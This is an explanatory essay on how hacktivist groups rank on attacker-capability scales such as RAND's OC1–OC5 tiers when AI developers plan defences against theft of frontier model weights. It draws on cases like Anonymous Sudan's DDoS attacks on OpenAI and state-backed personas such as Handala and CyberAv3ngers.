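# Where hacktivist groups fall on attacker capability scales for frontier model theft

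## Model weights, hacktivists and the reason for ranking attackers

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. A large language model such as GPT-4 uses them to compute every answer, so most of what the developer paid for ends up in one set of files. Anyone with a copy of those files and the hardware to run them can use the model without the developer's permission or knowledge.

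How strongly a developer should guard the weights depends on who might try to steal them. Potential attackers range from lone amateurs to intelligence services. It isn't obvious where in this range to place hacktivist groups, which break into or disrupt computer systems mainly for a political or ideological cause.

### What a thief gets

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), compares the cost of training a model with the cost of running one. Training GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years (years of work by a single graphics chip) and a reported $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. RAND estimated that running a finished model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. At that price, the money spent training GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens.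 These figures date from 2024, but they give an idea of how much a thief saves by skipping the training. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together. RAND considered the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and thought an attacker might be able to infer it from them.

Theft also removes the developer's controls. Sella Nevo, the first author of the RAND report, explained in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that a developer can monitor what customers do through its programming interface (API) but not what someone does with a private copy. Someone with the weights can also undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests.

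Rodriguez questioned how much a stolen model is worth, since newer models will soon overtake it. Nevo thought this depended on what the defender fears. If countries are competing for economic advantage, the model's ageing matters, though even then the theft might save the thief years. If the fear is that somebody will use the model to do something terrible, it doesn't help that the developer has a better one a few months later. Hacktivists aren't usually competing to build models, so misuse or publication is the more relevant worry.

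Nobody can take back a stolen copy of a model's weights. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. In both, the copy apparently came from someone with legitimate access.

An outage is a much milder harm than the theft of model weights. A denial-of-service attack floods a service with traffic until customers can't reach it, and the service comes back when the flood stops. A leaked email archive is closer to stolen weights, since nobody can take back either one. But emails do their damage when people read them, so a fragment of the archive is often enough to embarrass a company. A weight thief needs nearly the whole set, because half of it won't run as the original model. Frontier models, those that match or beat the best of their day, take up terabytes, and RAND expected that size to make unauthorised copying easier to notice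 or prevent.

### What hacktivists usually do

Much hacktivism is a way of getting attention. Groups deface a victim's web page by replacing it with their own message, or hijack a social media account for much the same purpose. One hijacking drew wide attention in 2013, when a false post on the Associated Press's Twitter account said that a bombing at the White House had injured President Obama. *Syrian hacker who served Assad regime gets 42 months in US prison* (Otto, 2026) identifies Ahmad Umar Agha as the man who posted it.

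Denial of service is another common hacktivist tactic, and it doesn't require entry into the victim's systems. In a hack-and-leak operation, the group breaks in, copies emails or documents and publishes them. Some groups go further and wipe data or interfere with equipment. Hack-and-leak is the most similar of these activities to weight theft, because the group has to find particular data and get it out.

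The Justice Department's prosecution of Victoria Dubranova, a Ukrainian national, spans much of this range. It brought two indictments against her over her alleged work for the pro-Russian groups CyberArmyofRussia_Reborn and NoName057(16). Prosecutors accuse her of cyberattacks and computer intrusions against victims that include critical infrastructure.

A group labelled hacktivist can also have a government behind it. US authorities describe both of Dubranova's alleged groups as sponsored by the Russian state. In Agha's case, the Justice Department says in *Syrian Man Sentenced for Wide-Ranging Hacking Conspiracy* (2026) that members of Bashar al-Assad's inner circle, including the commander of Syria's General Intelligence Directorate, organised and led the conspiracy. Anyone placing such a group on a capability scale has to decide whether to count the government's resources as the group's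 own.

### The steps of an intrusion

An outsider must take more steps to copy weights out of a guarded network than to flood a website with traffic, and a few technical terms describe those steps.

Many break-ins begin with a software flaw. A zero-day is a flaw that neither the vendor nor the security community yet knows about, so no patch exists. A known flaw has already been reported and usually has a patch, but attackers can still exploit it because some organisations have not installed the patch.

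Three terms describe what an intruder does after getting in. Persistence means keeping access over time without the defenders finding and removing the intruder. Lateral movement means going from the first compromised machine to others on the same network, which is usually necessary because the first machine is unlikely to hold what the intruder wants. Exfiltration means copying data out of the victim's systems.

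The SolarWinds hack, which began in 2019, shows how a very capable attacker carries out the later steps. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that, by most estimates, an espionage group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service was responsible. The attackers put a backdoor in updates to a widely used software product, and 18,000 organisations installed them. The attackers then chose more than 200 of these organisations for closer attention. Their malware stayed inactive in each network for about two weeks before contacting its operators, who could then have it steal emails, documents and certificates or spread to other machines. A human operator controlled each of these intrusions by hand. The attackers had access for an estimated 14 months before anyone detected them.

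A typical hacktivist group is unlikely to manage that. As far as the public record shows, the best-documented hacktivist attack on an AI company involved none of these steps inside the company's network.

### Anonymous Sudan against ChatGPT

On 7 November 2023 ChatGPT and OpenAI's API suffered partial outages for about two and a half hours, and a major outage followed the next morning, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT is down again*. More trouble came later that day. OpenAI's incident log, *Periodic outages across ChatGPT and API* (2023), opens at 12:03 Pacific time on 8 November and closes at 13:21 on 9 November, a little over 25 hours later. It lists four affected services: the API, ChatGPT, Playground and Labs. On the evening of the 8th, OpenAI put the outages down to abnormal traffic "reflective of a DDoS attack". (DDoS stands for distributed denial of service, in which the flood comes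 from many machines at once.)

OpenAI named no attacker at the time. A group calling itself Anonymous Sudan used the messaging service Telegram to claim the attack. SecurityWeek reported that the group's reasons included OpenAI being an American company and its alleged cooperation with Israel. FBI special agent Elliott Peterson later backed the claim in a March 2024 *Affidavit*, stating that Anonymous Sudan had attacked OpenAI and caused intermittent outages. The group had threatened to continue unless the company changed its chatbot's behaviour and dismissed its head of research.

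Peterson concluded that the group was led by individuals based in Sudan, not by Russian state hackers in disguise, as some researchers and journalists had suspected. The group did sometimes appear to act in concert with Killnet, a pro-Russian hacktivist collective. Peterson traced the operation mainly to Ahmed Salah Yousif Omer and one co-conspirator. A sibling of Ahmed's told Peterson that he had written some of the attack tool's code himself, and that Ahmed ran the tool from a laptop in places including the family's shared home in Sudan.

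Peterson found logs of more than 35,000 attacks by this small operation in about a year. Microsoft employees told him that attacks in June 2023 had disrupted Outlook and services on the company's Azure cloud, at a cost of millions of dollars. Operators of such tools ordinarily break into thousands of computers to generate the traffic, but this group didn't need to. Amazon's staff found that the traffic came through devices whose owners had configured them to forward certain kinds of internet traffic automatically. The power of the attacks is therefore poor evidence that the brothers could break into a well-defended network.

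In October 2024, prosecutors unsealed an indictment of Ahmed, 22, and his brother Alaa Salah Yusuuf Omer, 27, and named ChatGPT among the targets, CBS News reported. Both men are charged with conspiring to damage protected computers, and Ahmed faces three further counts of damaging them. The Justice Department put the harm to American victims at more than $10 million in an announcement reproduced in Flashpoint's *Two Sudanese Nationals Indicted for Alleged Role in Anonymous Sudan Cyberattacks* (2024). One attack closed the emergency department of a Los Angeles hospital to incoming patients for about eight hours. The authorities had seized the attack tool in March 2024, the same month the brothers were arrested abroad. These remain allegations, and no report of a trial or sentence has surfaced.

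The Justice Department's *Indictment* cites the part of US computer crime law that covers impairing a computer, but not the separate provision on obtaining information from one without authorisation. Peterson's account of the OpenAI attack matches the charges. He describes outages and demands, but no entry into the company's systems and no copied data. The attackers flooded a public-facing service that OpenAI has to keep open for its customers. Even a successful flood returns no data to the sender, so a larger one would not have brought the group closer to the weights.

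Anonymous Sudan belongs in the hacktivist category, if only because the definition includes the word "mainly", but it also rented out its tool. An FBI informant negotiated access for $600, and the group advertised a subscription at $150 a day. Its Telegram channel mixed proof of successful attacks with invitations to subscribe, and in March 2024 the group invited a Bahraini internet provider to "make a deal" if it wanted an attack to stop. SecurityWeek treated the group as a business in its headline, *Anonymous Sudan DDoS Service Disrupted, Members Charged by US*. But Martin Estrada, the US attorney in charge of the case, told the Washington Post, in a story carried by Stars and Stripes (2024), that ideology predominated, "with financial sprinkled in". The group's demand that OpenAI sack its head of research fits Estrada's reading, as it is hard to see what a purely commercial operator would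 gain from it.

### No known theft of weights

A news search reaching into September 2026 found no hacktivist group claiming to hold a frontier developer's weights. This does not prove that no theft has happened, since a thief could keep it secret. But hacktivists generally want publicity, so a group that had stolen weights would have good reason to announce it.

A claim alone wouldn't settle the matter, because these groups exaggerate. In July 2023, Anonymous Sudan claimed to have "access to the back end" of a large video game platform. Company employees confirmed to Peterson that attacks had caused major disruption, but he reports no confirmation of back-end access. In March 2024, the group included a screenshot of Facebook services being down among its attack claims, but Peterson heard through a third party that the problem was internal to Facebook.

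Outages are also easy to mistake for hacktivist attacks. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed within roughly the same half hour on 3 September 2026, but that day doesn't belong on the list of such attacks. International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* records no finding of a denial-of-service attack, and OpenAI blamed its own outage on a routing error.

Two other incidents in 2026 came closer to the inside of an AI company, but hacktivists were not behind either. In April, members of a private Discord channel used a contractor's credentials to reach Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic was restricting to selected partners because of its hacking ability. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that they built simple websites with it, and that nothing indicated access beyond the contractor's environment. Because the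 model ran on machines they did not control, Anthropic could cut off their access, which it could not do to someone who had the weights.

In late July, three researchers from the company Hacktron carried out the other break-in while looking for a bug bounty, the reward companies pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. They exploited a flaw in the third-party software behind OpenAI's community forum, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. This gave them access to the ChatGPT accounts of some forum users, including OpenAI employees whose accounts connected to internal email. A politically motivated group could have used the same access for a hack-and-leak. To steal the weights, it would still have had to find a route from those accounts to wherever OpenAI keeps them, then copy terabytes out unnoticed.

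### Why rank attackers at all

Protection costs money and gets in the way of the work, so a developer has to decide which attackers to defend against. RAND points out that commercial models have to be available online more or less constantly, which limits how far a developer can isolate the machines that run them. Precautions that would frustrate an intelligence service are excessive if the realistic opponent is two people with a laptop, but defences built to stop those two people would be close to useless against a foreign government.

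A claim that weights are "secure" is incomplete unless it specifies which attackers they are secure against. Several developers have published policies that tie stronger safeguards to more capable models, but RAND argued that policymakers can't judge these commitments without a shared understanding of how much security particular measures actually provide. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and senior security staff at frontier AI companies, and defined five tiers of attack operations to provide a common vocabulary.

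The tiers classify operations by resources and capabilities, which is a better basis than notoriety or damage. Anonymous Sudan would rank high on damage because its attacks caused eight-figure losses and closed an emergency department. A ranking by damage would omit an intruder who had spent a year inside a developer's network but had not yet taken anything.

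## Reading the attacker scales

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) sorts attackers into five operational capacity categories, OC1 to OC5. Each definition gives the number of people, their skill, the time and money they spend, and what they had when they started.

### RAND's five tiers

| Tier and title | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
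| OC1, amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access to the victim |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal infrastructure, no access |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access (or an insider, who has access) |
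| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, experienced in a variety of professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built up over decades |

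Infrastructure here means the servers, tools and hijacked machines an attacker works from. OC4 adds things that a private group can't simply buy, such as legal cover from a government and the interception of communications. Its 100 people include spies and people who can carry out physical operations, as well as hackers. Nevo and colleagues estimate that the most capable countries can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. They reserve OC5 for the few operations that those countries care about most.

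OC3 is the most mixed tier because it covers insiders as well as crime syndicates. Insiders have far less money and expertise, but they can already reach sensitive resources. The two groups share a tier because robust protection against either takes a similar level of investment.

Hacktivists don't appear in any of the five definitions or their examples. The nearest examples are "capable hacker groups", under OC2, and "well-resourced terrorist organizations", under OC3. The terrorist example shows that a political group can reach OC3 without government backing, so hacktivists' motives don't rule them out of that tier, and their place depends on their resources.

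### How to apply the definitions

The titles are only intuitive examples, and Nevo and colleagues state that the definitions supersede them. This matters for hacktivists because the OC2 and OC3 titles both fit them badly. A politically motivated attack on an AI company isn't opportunistic, but it is still an OC2 operation if it consists of one capable person working for a few weeks with a few thousand dollars. Likewise, ten experienced professionals with major infrastructure and $1 million would be running an OC3 operation even if none of them wanted to make money from it.

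The definitions also apply to single operations, not to groups. The budget is what the attackers spend "on the specific operation", and prior access means access to one target, "the organization". If a group spreads its members, savings and years of activity over many victims, a tier based on those totals will be too high.

Anonymous Sudan is an extreme example of how little time a group can spend on each attack. Peterson found logs of more than 35,000 attacks in about a year. If the two brothers had each worked 2,000 hours in that time, they would have averaged about seven minutes per attack. Two people working full time for a year would put in 24 person-months across all those attacks, far more than the OC2 definition allows for one operation. Building the attack tool took extra work, but the definitions treat a finished tool as infrastructure, separate from the time spent on an operation.

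That average depends on where one operation ends and the next begins, which the tier definitions don't specify. *Rethinking Satellite Cybersecurity* (Peled, Aizikovich et al., 2026), which covers more than 200 satellite incidents, counts repeated disruptions as one incident if they belonged to the same campaign, affected the same area or service within a short period and followed a similar pattern. By that rule, Anonymous Sudan's repeated floods against OpenAI in November 2023 would be a single operation, and the average effort per operation would be well above seven minutes. The paper also rates the attacker's capability for each incident where the public evidence allows it, which is closer to RAND's method than giving each group a permanent rank.

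In practice, people use the tiers as labels for groups. Google DeepMind's safety policy refers to "RAND OC3 groups", according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), which surveys twelve developers' policies. RAND's own researchers do something similar in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which describes less capable attackers as "those with OC1 or OC2". This shorthand is harmless if the tier refers to the best operation the group could mount. It becomes misleading when people assign a tier based on a group's reputation without checking what the group put into a particular attack.

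#### The same group at different tiers

OC2 includes the operations of capable hacker groups "when executing untargeted or lower-priority attacks". Under this definition, the same group could rank higher when it prioritizes a specific target.

The other tiers also depend on effort as well as ability. Experienced hackers drop to OC1 when they attack indiscriminately and see what works. At the top of the scale, one country's routine operations are OC4 and its most important ones are OC5. A hacktivist group that usually attacks whichever websites are vulnerable might therefore be capable of more advanced attacks.

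A group that cares intensely about a target still needs roughly the people, time, money and infrastructure in the OC3 definition before its attack counts as OC3. Determination may help it gather them, especially if supporters will work unpaid.

#### Weak attacks, strong groups and lucky amateurs

Each tier includes the capacities of all the tiers below it. A group that can run an OC3 operation can also deface websites, so a long list of defacements is weak evidence about the most it could do. It makes sense to place a group by its most demanding known operation rather than its typical one. That operation gives a minimum estimate of the group's capacity, and the group may have run more demanding ones that are not publicly known.

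An attacker can succeed without putting much into an operation, so success alone doesn't indicate a high OC level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts to rate ways of stealing algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how behind AI progress. The experts considered several methods feasible even for OC1 attackers, including using exposed credentials and exploiting badly configured systems. These methods work mainly because of the defender's mistakes. If a lone amateur found an exposed password and used it to steal a very large archive, the operation would still be OC1.

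An attacker's chance of success also depends on what it is trying to steal. A valuable insight can leak in a short conversation or from a glimpse of a screen, but stealing a model requires copying terabytes of weights. A hacktivist operation could therefore have a fair chance of obtaining a developer's ideas and, at the same tier, almost no chance of obtaining its model. RAND deals with this by estimating the chance of success separately for each method of attack.

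### How far OC3 is from OC2

RAND describes the tiers as thresholds along a continuum of capabilities. For hacktivists without government backing, the threshold most in question is between OC2 and OC3, which differ widely in capability.

The maximum budget rises 100-fold from OC2 to OC3, from $10,000 to $1 million. The increase in labour depends on what "several" means. If several weeks means six weeks and several months means six months, OC2 allows about 1.4 person-months of work and OC3 allows 60, about 43 times as much. The factor falls to about 16 with eight weeks and three months, and rises to about 130 with three weeks and nine months. Even a 16-fold increase is large for a volunteer group.

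The jump from OC2 to OC3 is larger in people and money than the jump from OC3 to OC4, at least on the middle assumptions. Going from OC3 to OC4 multiplies the budget by ten and the labour by 20, from 60 person-months to 1,200. OC4 is still further out of reach for most hacktivists because it requires state resources.

Person-months don't reflect all of the difference between OC2 and OC3. OC2 requires someone "broadly capable" with personal infrastructure, while everyone in the OC3 benchmark is an experienced professional and the infrastructure is major. The calculation also treats people and time as interchangeable. One person working for five years would also put in 60 person-months, but would lack the range of skills that ten professionals might bring and couldn't do ten things at once.

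#### What the amounts of money mean

Zhang collected the costs of past attacks, which help put the $1 million OC3 maximum in perspective. The September 11 attacks cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars. Zhang also drew on a 2015 analysis by Oftedal of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. These were physical attacks, so they don't show what a computer intrusion costs, but they suggest that small ideological groups rarely spend close to $1 million on an operation.

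A small budget doesn't rule out OC3 on its own. The definitions don't specify whether the budget includes wages. If it does, $1 million for ten people over six months comes to about $16,700 per person per month, and pay for experienced professionals could use up most of that. Ten equally skilled volunteers could do the same work for much less. So the hundredfold difference in money probably exaggerates the gap for hacktivists, and the shortage of skilled people is likely to be the harder problem.

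#### What the durations mean

Long intrusions are fairly common, so one that lasts several months doesn't necessarily indicate an elite attacker. Zhang cites figures from the security company Mandiant on dwell time, the number of days an attacker spends in a network before being detected. The median in 2025 was 14 days. About 42% of intrusions lasted a week or less, but about 39% lasted more than a month, and 12% lasted more than six months.

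Dwell time differs from the time in RAND's definitions. As Zhang points out, it leaves out the preparation before the break-in. It can also overstate the effort afterwards, since one person can leave malicious software on a machine for months and hardly touch it. Staying in a network for half a year demonstrates a hacktivist group's persistence, but doesn't by itself show that the group put in the work of ten people.

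#### Operations between the tiers

Many operations could fall in the wide gap between OC2 and OC3. Suppose four hacktivists spend two months and $20,000 attacking one company from their own servers. Their eight person-months of work are nearly six times the OC2 benchmark but 13% of the OC3 benchmark. Their budget is twice the OC2 maximum and a fiftieth of the OC3 maximum.

This operation could be labelled OC2 or OC3. Each definition covers operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" its benchmark, so the benchmark is an upper limit. This operation exceeds the limit for OC2, and by that reading it belongs in OC3. But Nevo and colleagues also suggest looking for the category that "best fits" an operation, and the labour and money here are both proportionally closer to OC2.

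A developer choosing its defences should probably treat the benchmarks as ceilings, because measures meant to stop one person with $10,000 may not stop four people with $20,000. But calling those four people an OC3 group would suggest a group several times larger and much better funded, so a description that uses the label should also give the group's size and budget.

#### The definitions in 2026

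Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the framework to algorithmic insights in 2026 and reprinted the five tier definitions word for word. They changed the list of attack methods and the recommended defences, so the two reports differ on what an operation of a given tier can achieve.

The fixed figures could become harder to apply as hackers' tools improve. If an AI system lets one person do the work of ten, counting people will understate the operation's capability. The phrase "comparable to" allows for this, since an operation can be as capable as ten professionals without employing ten. Rating it on that basis would require evidence of what the person and the tools had achieved together.

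### Where other scales put hacktivists

Some other scales do name hacktivists. *Evaluating the Security of Aircraft Systems* (Habler, Bitton and Shabtai, 2022) sorts potential attackers of aircraft into six tiers by their capabilities, potential for harm and resources. Hacktivists share tier 3 with unorganised crime groups. They rank above lone wolves (tier 1) and criminals (tier 2), and below organised crime groups and cyber mercenaries (tier 4), state-sponsored organisations (tier 5) and intelligence agencies (tier 6).

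The aviation scale's tier 3, which includes hacktivists, appears to sit below OC3 despite the shared number. Organised crime is in tier 4 of the aviation scale, whereas RAND's examples for OC3 include the world's best-known criminal hacker groups. This comparison is rough because Habler and colleagues give no headcounts, budgets or durations for their tiers.

Another problem with borrowing their ranking is that it reflects the dangers to aircraft. They compare the capabilities each tier could plausibly acquire. Tier 3 attackers have three that are improbable for tier 2: getting close to an aircraft in flight, operating a drone and gaining access to passengers' devices. None of these would help much in copying files from a data centre.

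Tier 2 criminals steal corporate data and personal information for profit, while tier 3 attackers usually want destruction and chaos. An AI developer worried about theft might reasonably consider the data thieves more dangerous than the hacktivists, even though the thieves rank lower on this scale. Habler and colleagues also consider supply chain tampering improbable for tier 3 attackers, but not for tier 4. That difference applies to AI companies, which also depend on other people's software and equipment.

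#### Type and skill in separate fields

STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a standard format that governments and companies use to share information about cyber threats. Zhang describes version 2.1 as having separate fields for an attacker's type, role and sophistication. There are twelve types, including criminal, hacker and terrorist, and seven roles, such as malware author and sponsor. Sophistication has seven levels: none, minimal, intermediate, advanced, expert, innovator and strategic.

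Lower sophistication levels describe people who use existing tools without understanding them, and higher levels describe people who discover and exploit previously unknown weaknesses. Type is separate from sophistication, so an analyst can record what kind of group is responsible without judging its skill, and two hacktivist groups can have very different levels.

This avoids the main weakness of the aviation scale, where the word "hacktivist" alone determines the rank. But the levels don't include headcounts or budgets, and Zhang sees them as labels for sharing intelligence, not as a graded scale for analysis. Nevo and colleagues refer to an earlier version of STIX for qualitative descriptions of some of the factors they combined into RAND's single scale.

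#### Six ratings instead of one

Zhang's own scheme also keeps the factors separate. It began as a master's project at Tsinghua University, finished in June 2026, and people have had little time to test it. It is meant to help developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, describe the people who might misuse those models. Such people don't need to steal the weights, so the scheme has no overall rating for the ability to break into a developer's network.

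A profile consists of six ratings:

- technical sophistication, meaning skill in running and modifying AI models
- prior knowledge of the field in which the attacker wants to do harm, such as biology or hacking
- organisational capacity
- operational infrastructure
- financial capacity
- time horizon

Each rating has five levels, except infrastructure, which has four. An expert hacker with no AI experience could score high on prior knowledge but low on technical sophistication, which, despite its name, does not measure hacking ability.

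One of Zhang's two worked examples is a useful comparison, though neither is a hacktivist group. It is a criminal group of five people with informal leadership, rented infrastructure and between $50,000 and $1 million. They want a quick payoff, so their time horizon is between a day and a week. No single tier on RAND's scale fits this group, because it has far more money than OC2 allows but works to a schedule closer to OC1.

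At least one AI developer, Magic, has considered a similarly uneven attacker. Its policy, which Zhang quotes, describes someone with an undergraduate's skill in computer science who has three months and spends $1 million on computing power. That is the maximum OC3 budget, but the attacker is one fairly inexperienced person. Hacktivist groups may be uneven in the opposite direction, with plenty of time and hardly any money.

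Zhang argues that describing two such different attackers as "moderately capable" would hide what matters about each of them. RAND accepts that its single scale is a simplification and defends it as a way to make rough comparisons. Both positions are reasonable. A developer that has to choose one set of defences needs some overall ranking, but six ratings are more informative about a group with an unusual mixture of strengths.

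### Why the ranks don't convert

The third level has a different meaning on each of these scales.

| Scale | What it rates | Number of levels | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Operations | 5 | Ten professionals, several months and up to $1 million, or an insider |
| Habler and colleagues | Types of attacker | 6 | Hacktivists and unorganised crime groups |
| STIX 2.1 | Sophistication | 7 | Intermediate |
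| Zhang, organisational capacity | Size and structure of the group | 5 | 12 to 30 people with defined roles |
| Zhang, financial capacity | Money available | 5 | $50,000 to $1 million |
| Zhang, time horizon | Length of the effort | 5 | One week to one month |

Adjusting for the number of levels doesn't solve the problem, because RAND's benchmark OC3 operation falls at three different levels on Zhang's scales. Its ten people put it at level 2 for organisational capacity, which covers groups of about four to twelve. Its $1 million budget is at the top of level 3 for money, and its six-month duration is at the top of level 4 for time.

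The Conti ransomware gang is another example. Zhang puts its campaigns in the $1 million to $10 million band, above the OC3 maximum, even though Conti is the kind of group that OC3's title suggests. This mismatch probably arises because a campaign can include attacks on many victims, each a separate operation with a smaller budget. Comparing only the totals would put Conti in OC4, alongside groups with the resources of a state.

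Each scale would also rate the four hacktivists with two months and $20,000 differently. They are in tier 3 of the aviation scale only because they are hacktivists, and would stay there with ten times the money. On Zhang's scheme they get a 2 for money, a 4 for time, and either a 1 or a 2 for organisation, depending on whether one of them leads the others. Their STIX level depends on their skill, which can't be judged from the group's size and budget. On RAND's scale they are between OC2 and OC3.

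The only reliable way to convert a group's rank from one scale to another is to rate the group again using the facts about its people, money, time and tools. If a report gives the rank but not those facts, the rank can't be converted reliably.

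## Deciding whose people, money and access to count

Before rating a group by people, money, time and tools, an assessor has to decide which of these to count as the group's own. The people behind a Telegram channel may be volunteers or the staff of an intelligence ministry. They may have bought their malware from criminals, or have a friend inside the company they are attacking.

RAND's tiers depend on what an operation has, regardless of who supplied it. The basic rule is therefore to count everything that goes into the operation and exclude whatever the supplier keeps for other work. Governments, criminals and employees contribute different things, so the rule needs some detail for each.

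### State-backed personas

A state-backed persona is a group that presents itself as hacktivist although a government runs, funds or supplies it. If a government runs the group, government officers are the attackers, and the assessor should count them and whatever their agency gives them. If the government only funds the group, the assessor should count the money and anything it buys. Government approval alone adds little beyond some protection from arrest.

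#### Cyber Army of Russia Reborn and NoName057(16)

The US charges of December 2025 against Victoria Dubranova allege that the Russian government had a role in two groups. The Justice Department says the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, founded, funded and directed one of them, CyberArmyofRussia_Reborn (CARR). Someone using the name "Cyber_1ce_Killer", which prosecutors associate with at least one GRU officer, told CARR's leaders what kinds of victims to attack. His organisation also paid for criminal services, including subscriptions to denial-of-service tools.

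The Russian state may have contributed more technical labour to NoName057(16) than to CARR, although prosecutors call NoName "state-sanctioned" and CARR "state-sponsored", which sounds like a closer tie. NoName's members allegedly included several employees of CISM, an information technology organisation that Russia's president established by order in 2018. CISM helped develop the group's attack tool, and its employees built the network behind it. Under the counting rule, those employees and their work count as part of NoName's operations.

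These allegations are unusually specific about who paid and who did the work, but they are unproven, and Dubranova pleaded not guilty in both cases.

Even if every allegation is true, CARR doesn't automatically reach OC4. It had more than 100 members at times, which matches the OC4 headcount, but some were juveniles, and the OC4 benchmark assumes experienced people from several professions. The charges describe the GRU giving instructions and paying for services, but not lending CARR a team of its own hackers.

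#### CyberAv3ngers

In November 2023, CyberAv3ngers began attacking industrial controllers, the small computers that run equipment such as water pumps. They compromised at least 75 devices made by the Israeli company Unitronics. A US government statement, reproduced in Iran Watch's *Designating Iranian Cyber Officials* (2024), says the attackers used default credentials to display an anti-Israel message on the controllers' screens. A hobbyist could do this, so the operation looks like OC1.

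The United States attributes it to the Cyber-Electronic Command of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces, and sanctioned six of the command's officials in February 2024. The Treasury Department's announcement, *Treasury Sanctions Actors Responsible for Malicious Cyber Activities on Critical Infrastructure*, gives their positions as the legal basis and doesn't accuse any of them of personally hacking the controllers. The announcement doesn't name the persona, but CyberScoop's *U.S. government sanctions Iranian officials over Pennsylvania water facility hack* names it and calls it "flimsy".

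A joint advisory from the FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE and CNMF, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), states the link explicitly. The US government has been consistent about the link for more than two years, though these documents mostly assert it without giving evidence. The advisory also describes a newer campaign, under way since at least March 2026, that disrupted controllers from a different manufacturer. The agencies attribute it only to "Iranian-affiliated" actors, so similar targets alone don't justify adding it to CyberAv3ngers' record.

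#### Handala

Handala presents itself as a pro-Palestinian hacktivist group, but SecurityWeek reports that the security community widely regards it as a cover for Void Manticore, an Iranian state-sponsored actor. Check Point Research's *Handala Hack* (2026) links Void Manticore to Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security (MOIS) and says Void Manticore also operates the personas Karma and Homeland Justice.

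In March 2026 the Justice Department seized four web domains that it said MOIS had used for these personas. The FBI had linked the domains to one another through shared leak sites, Iranian internet addresses and a common "playbook" of destructive attacks and leaks. The shared leak sites suggest common operators and the addresses point to Iran, but neither identifies a particular ministry, so the attribution to MOIS depends on the rest of the FBI's case. A court approved the seizure, which requires less proof than a criminal conviction. Even so, the US government and several security companies agree on the attribution, and the evidence is better than for CyberAv3ngers.

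DomainTools' *Handala* (2026) describes the personas as interchangeable "veneers" over the same underlying capability. If that's right, their records should be combined. Check Point Research found that Handala mostly does quick, hands-on work inside its victims' networks, which is little evidence of how long it can keep access. But the Homeland Justice website hosted documents stolen from the Albanian government, and Iranian hackers had been inside Albania's networks for over a year, according to The Record's *FBI takes down leak sites tied to Iran's Ministry of Intelligence*. A rating based only on Handala's own attacks would miss that long-term access.

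CP24's *Iran-linked hackers restore website after U.S. seizes domains* (2026) reported that Handala's website was working again a day after the seizure. This is weak evidence of state resources, since almost anyone can register a new domain.

#### Predatory Sparrow

Predatory Sparrow presents itself as a group of Iranian dissidents, though many observers suspect links to the Israeli government. eSecurity Planet's *The Shadow War* credits the group with disabling Iranian rail operations in 2021, attacking a steel plant in 2022 (reportedly causing fires), and shutting down most of Iran's petrol stations in 2023.

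The public case that Israel sponsors Predatory Sparrow is weaker than the case that Iran or Russia is behind the other personas. It seems to rest largely on the choice of targets and the skill of the attacks. An assessor who infers a state sponsor from the sophistication of the attacks, and then raises the group's rating because it has a state sponsor, counts the same evidence twice. It's better to rate the group on what its operations demonstrably required and to list the sponsor as a separate assumption.

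#### How an OC1 persona can have an OC4 sponsor

The Unitronics attack was cheap and simple. Based on what is publicly known, it was an OC1 operation, even though the people responsible apparently worked for a military command with far greater resources.

An AI developer is more interested in what resources the same people could put into stealing weights, which it can't learn from a message on a hacked screen. If the sponsor made the theft a priority, it could add specialists, keep them on the task for a year, intercept communications and protect everyone involved from arrest. Those resources fit OC4, a tier that Nevo and colleagues say includes operations by many foreign intelligence agencies.

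An assessor should record two capability tiers for a state-backed persona, one for the observed operation and one for what the sponsor could plausibly commit to the target.

A sponsor doesn't necessarily support everything its hackers do. In August 2026 the US sanctioned alleged members of the Mabna Institute in Tehran, who are not hacktivists. According to The Hacker News' *U.S. Sanctions Iran-Linked Hackers Behind Critical Infrastructure Breaches* (2026), the Treasury said that the group often works for Iran's intelligence ministry (MOIS), but that some members put their own profits first and some have attacked Iranian companies. One member allegedly took over a cryptocurrency wallet holding more than $30,000 in Bitcoin. The ministry's resources shouldn't count towards that theft unless it supplied something for it.

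### Groups that buy from criminals

Handala has used Rhadamanthys, an information-stealing program that criminals sell on darknet forums. Check Point Research's *Iranian MOIS Actors & the Cyber Crime Connection* (2026) describes how the group delivered it in phishing emails to Israeli targets, alongside its own data-wiping software. An assessor should include the price of Rhadamanthys in the operation's budget but not count its makers as Handala's people, since they only sold the group a product.

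Buying an off-the-shelf tool for $10,000 or less doesn't lift an OC2 operation to OC3, even if the tool took professionals a long time to write, because RAND's OC2 budget already allows for such purchases. If the seller's staff help with the intrusion, however, they count toward the headcount because they are working on the operation.

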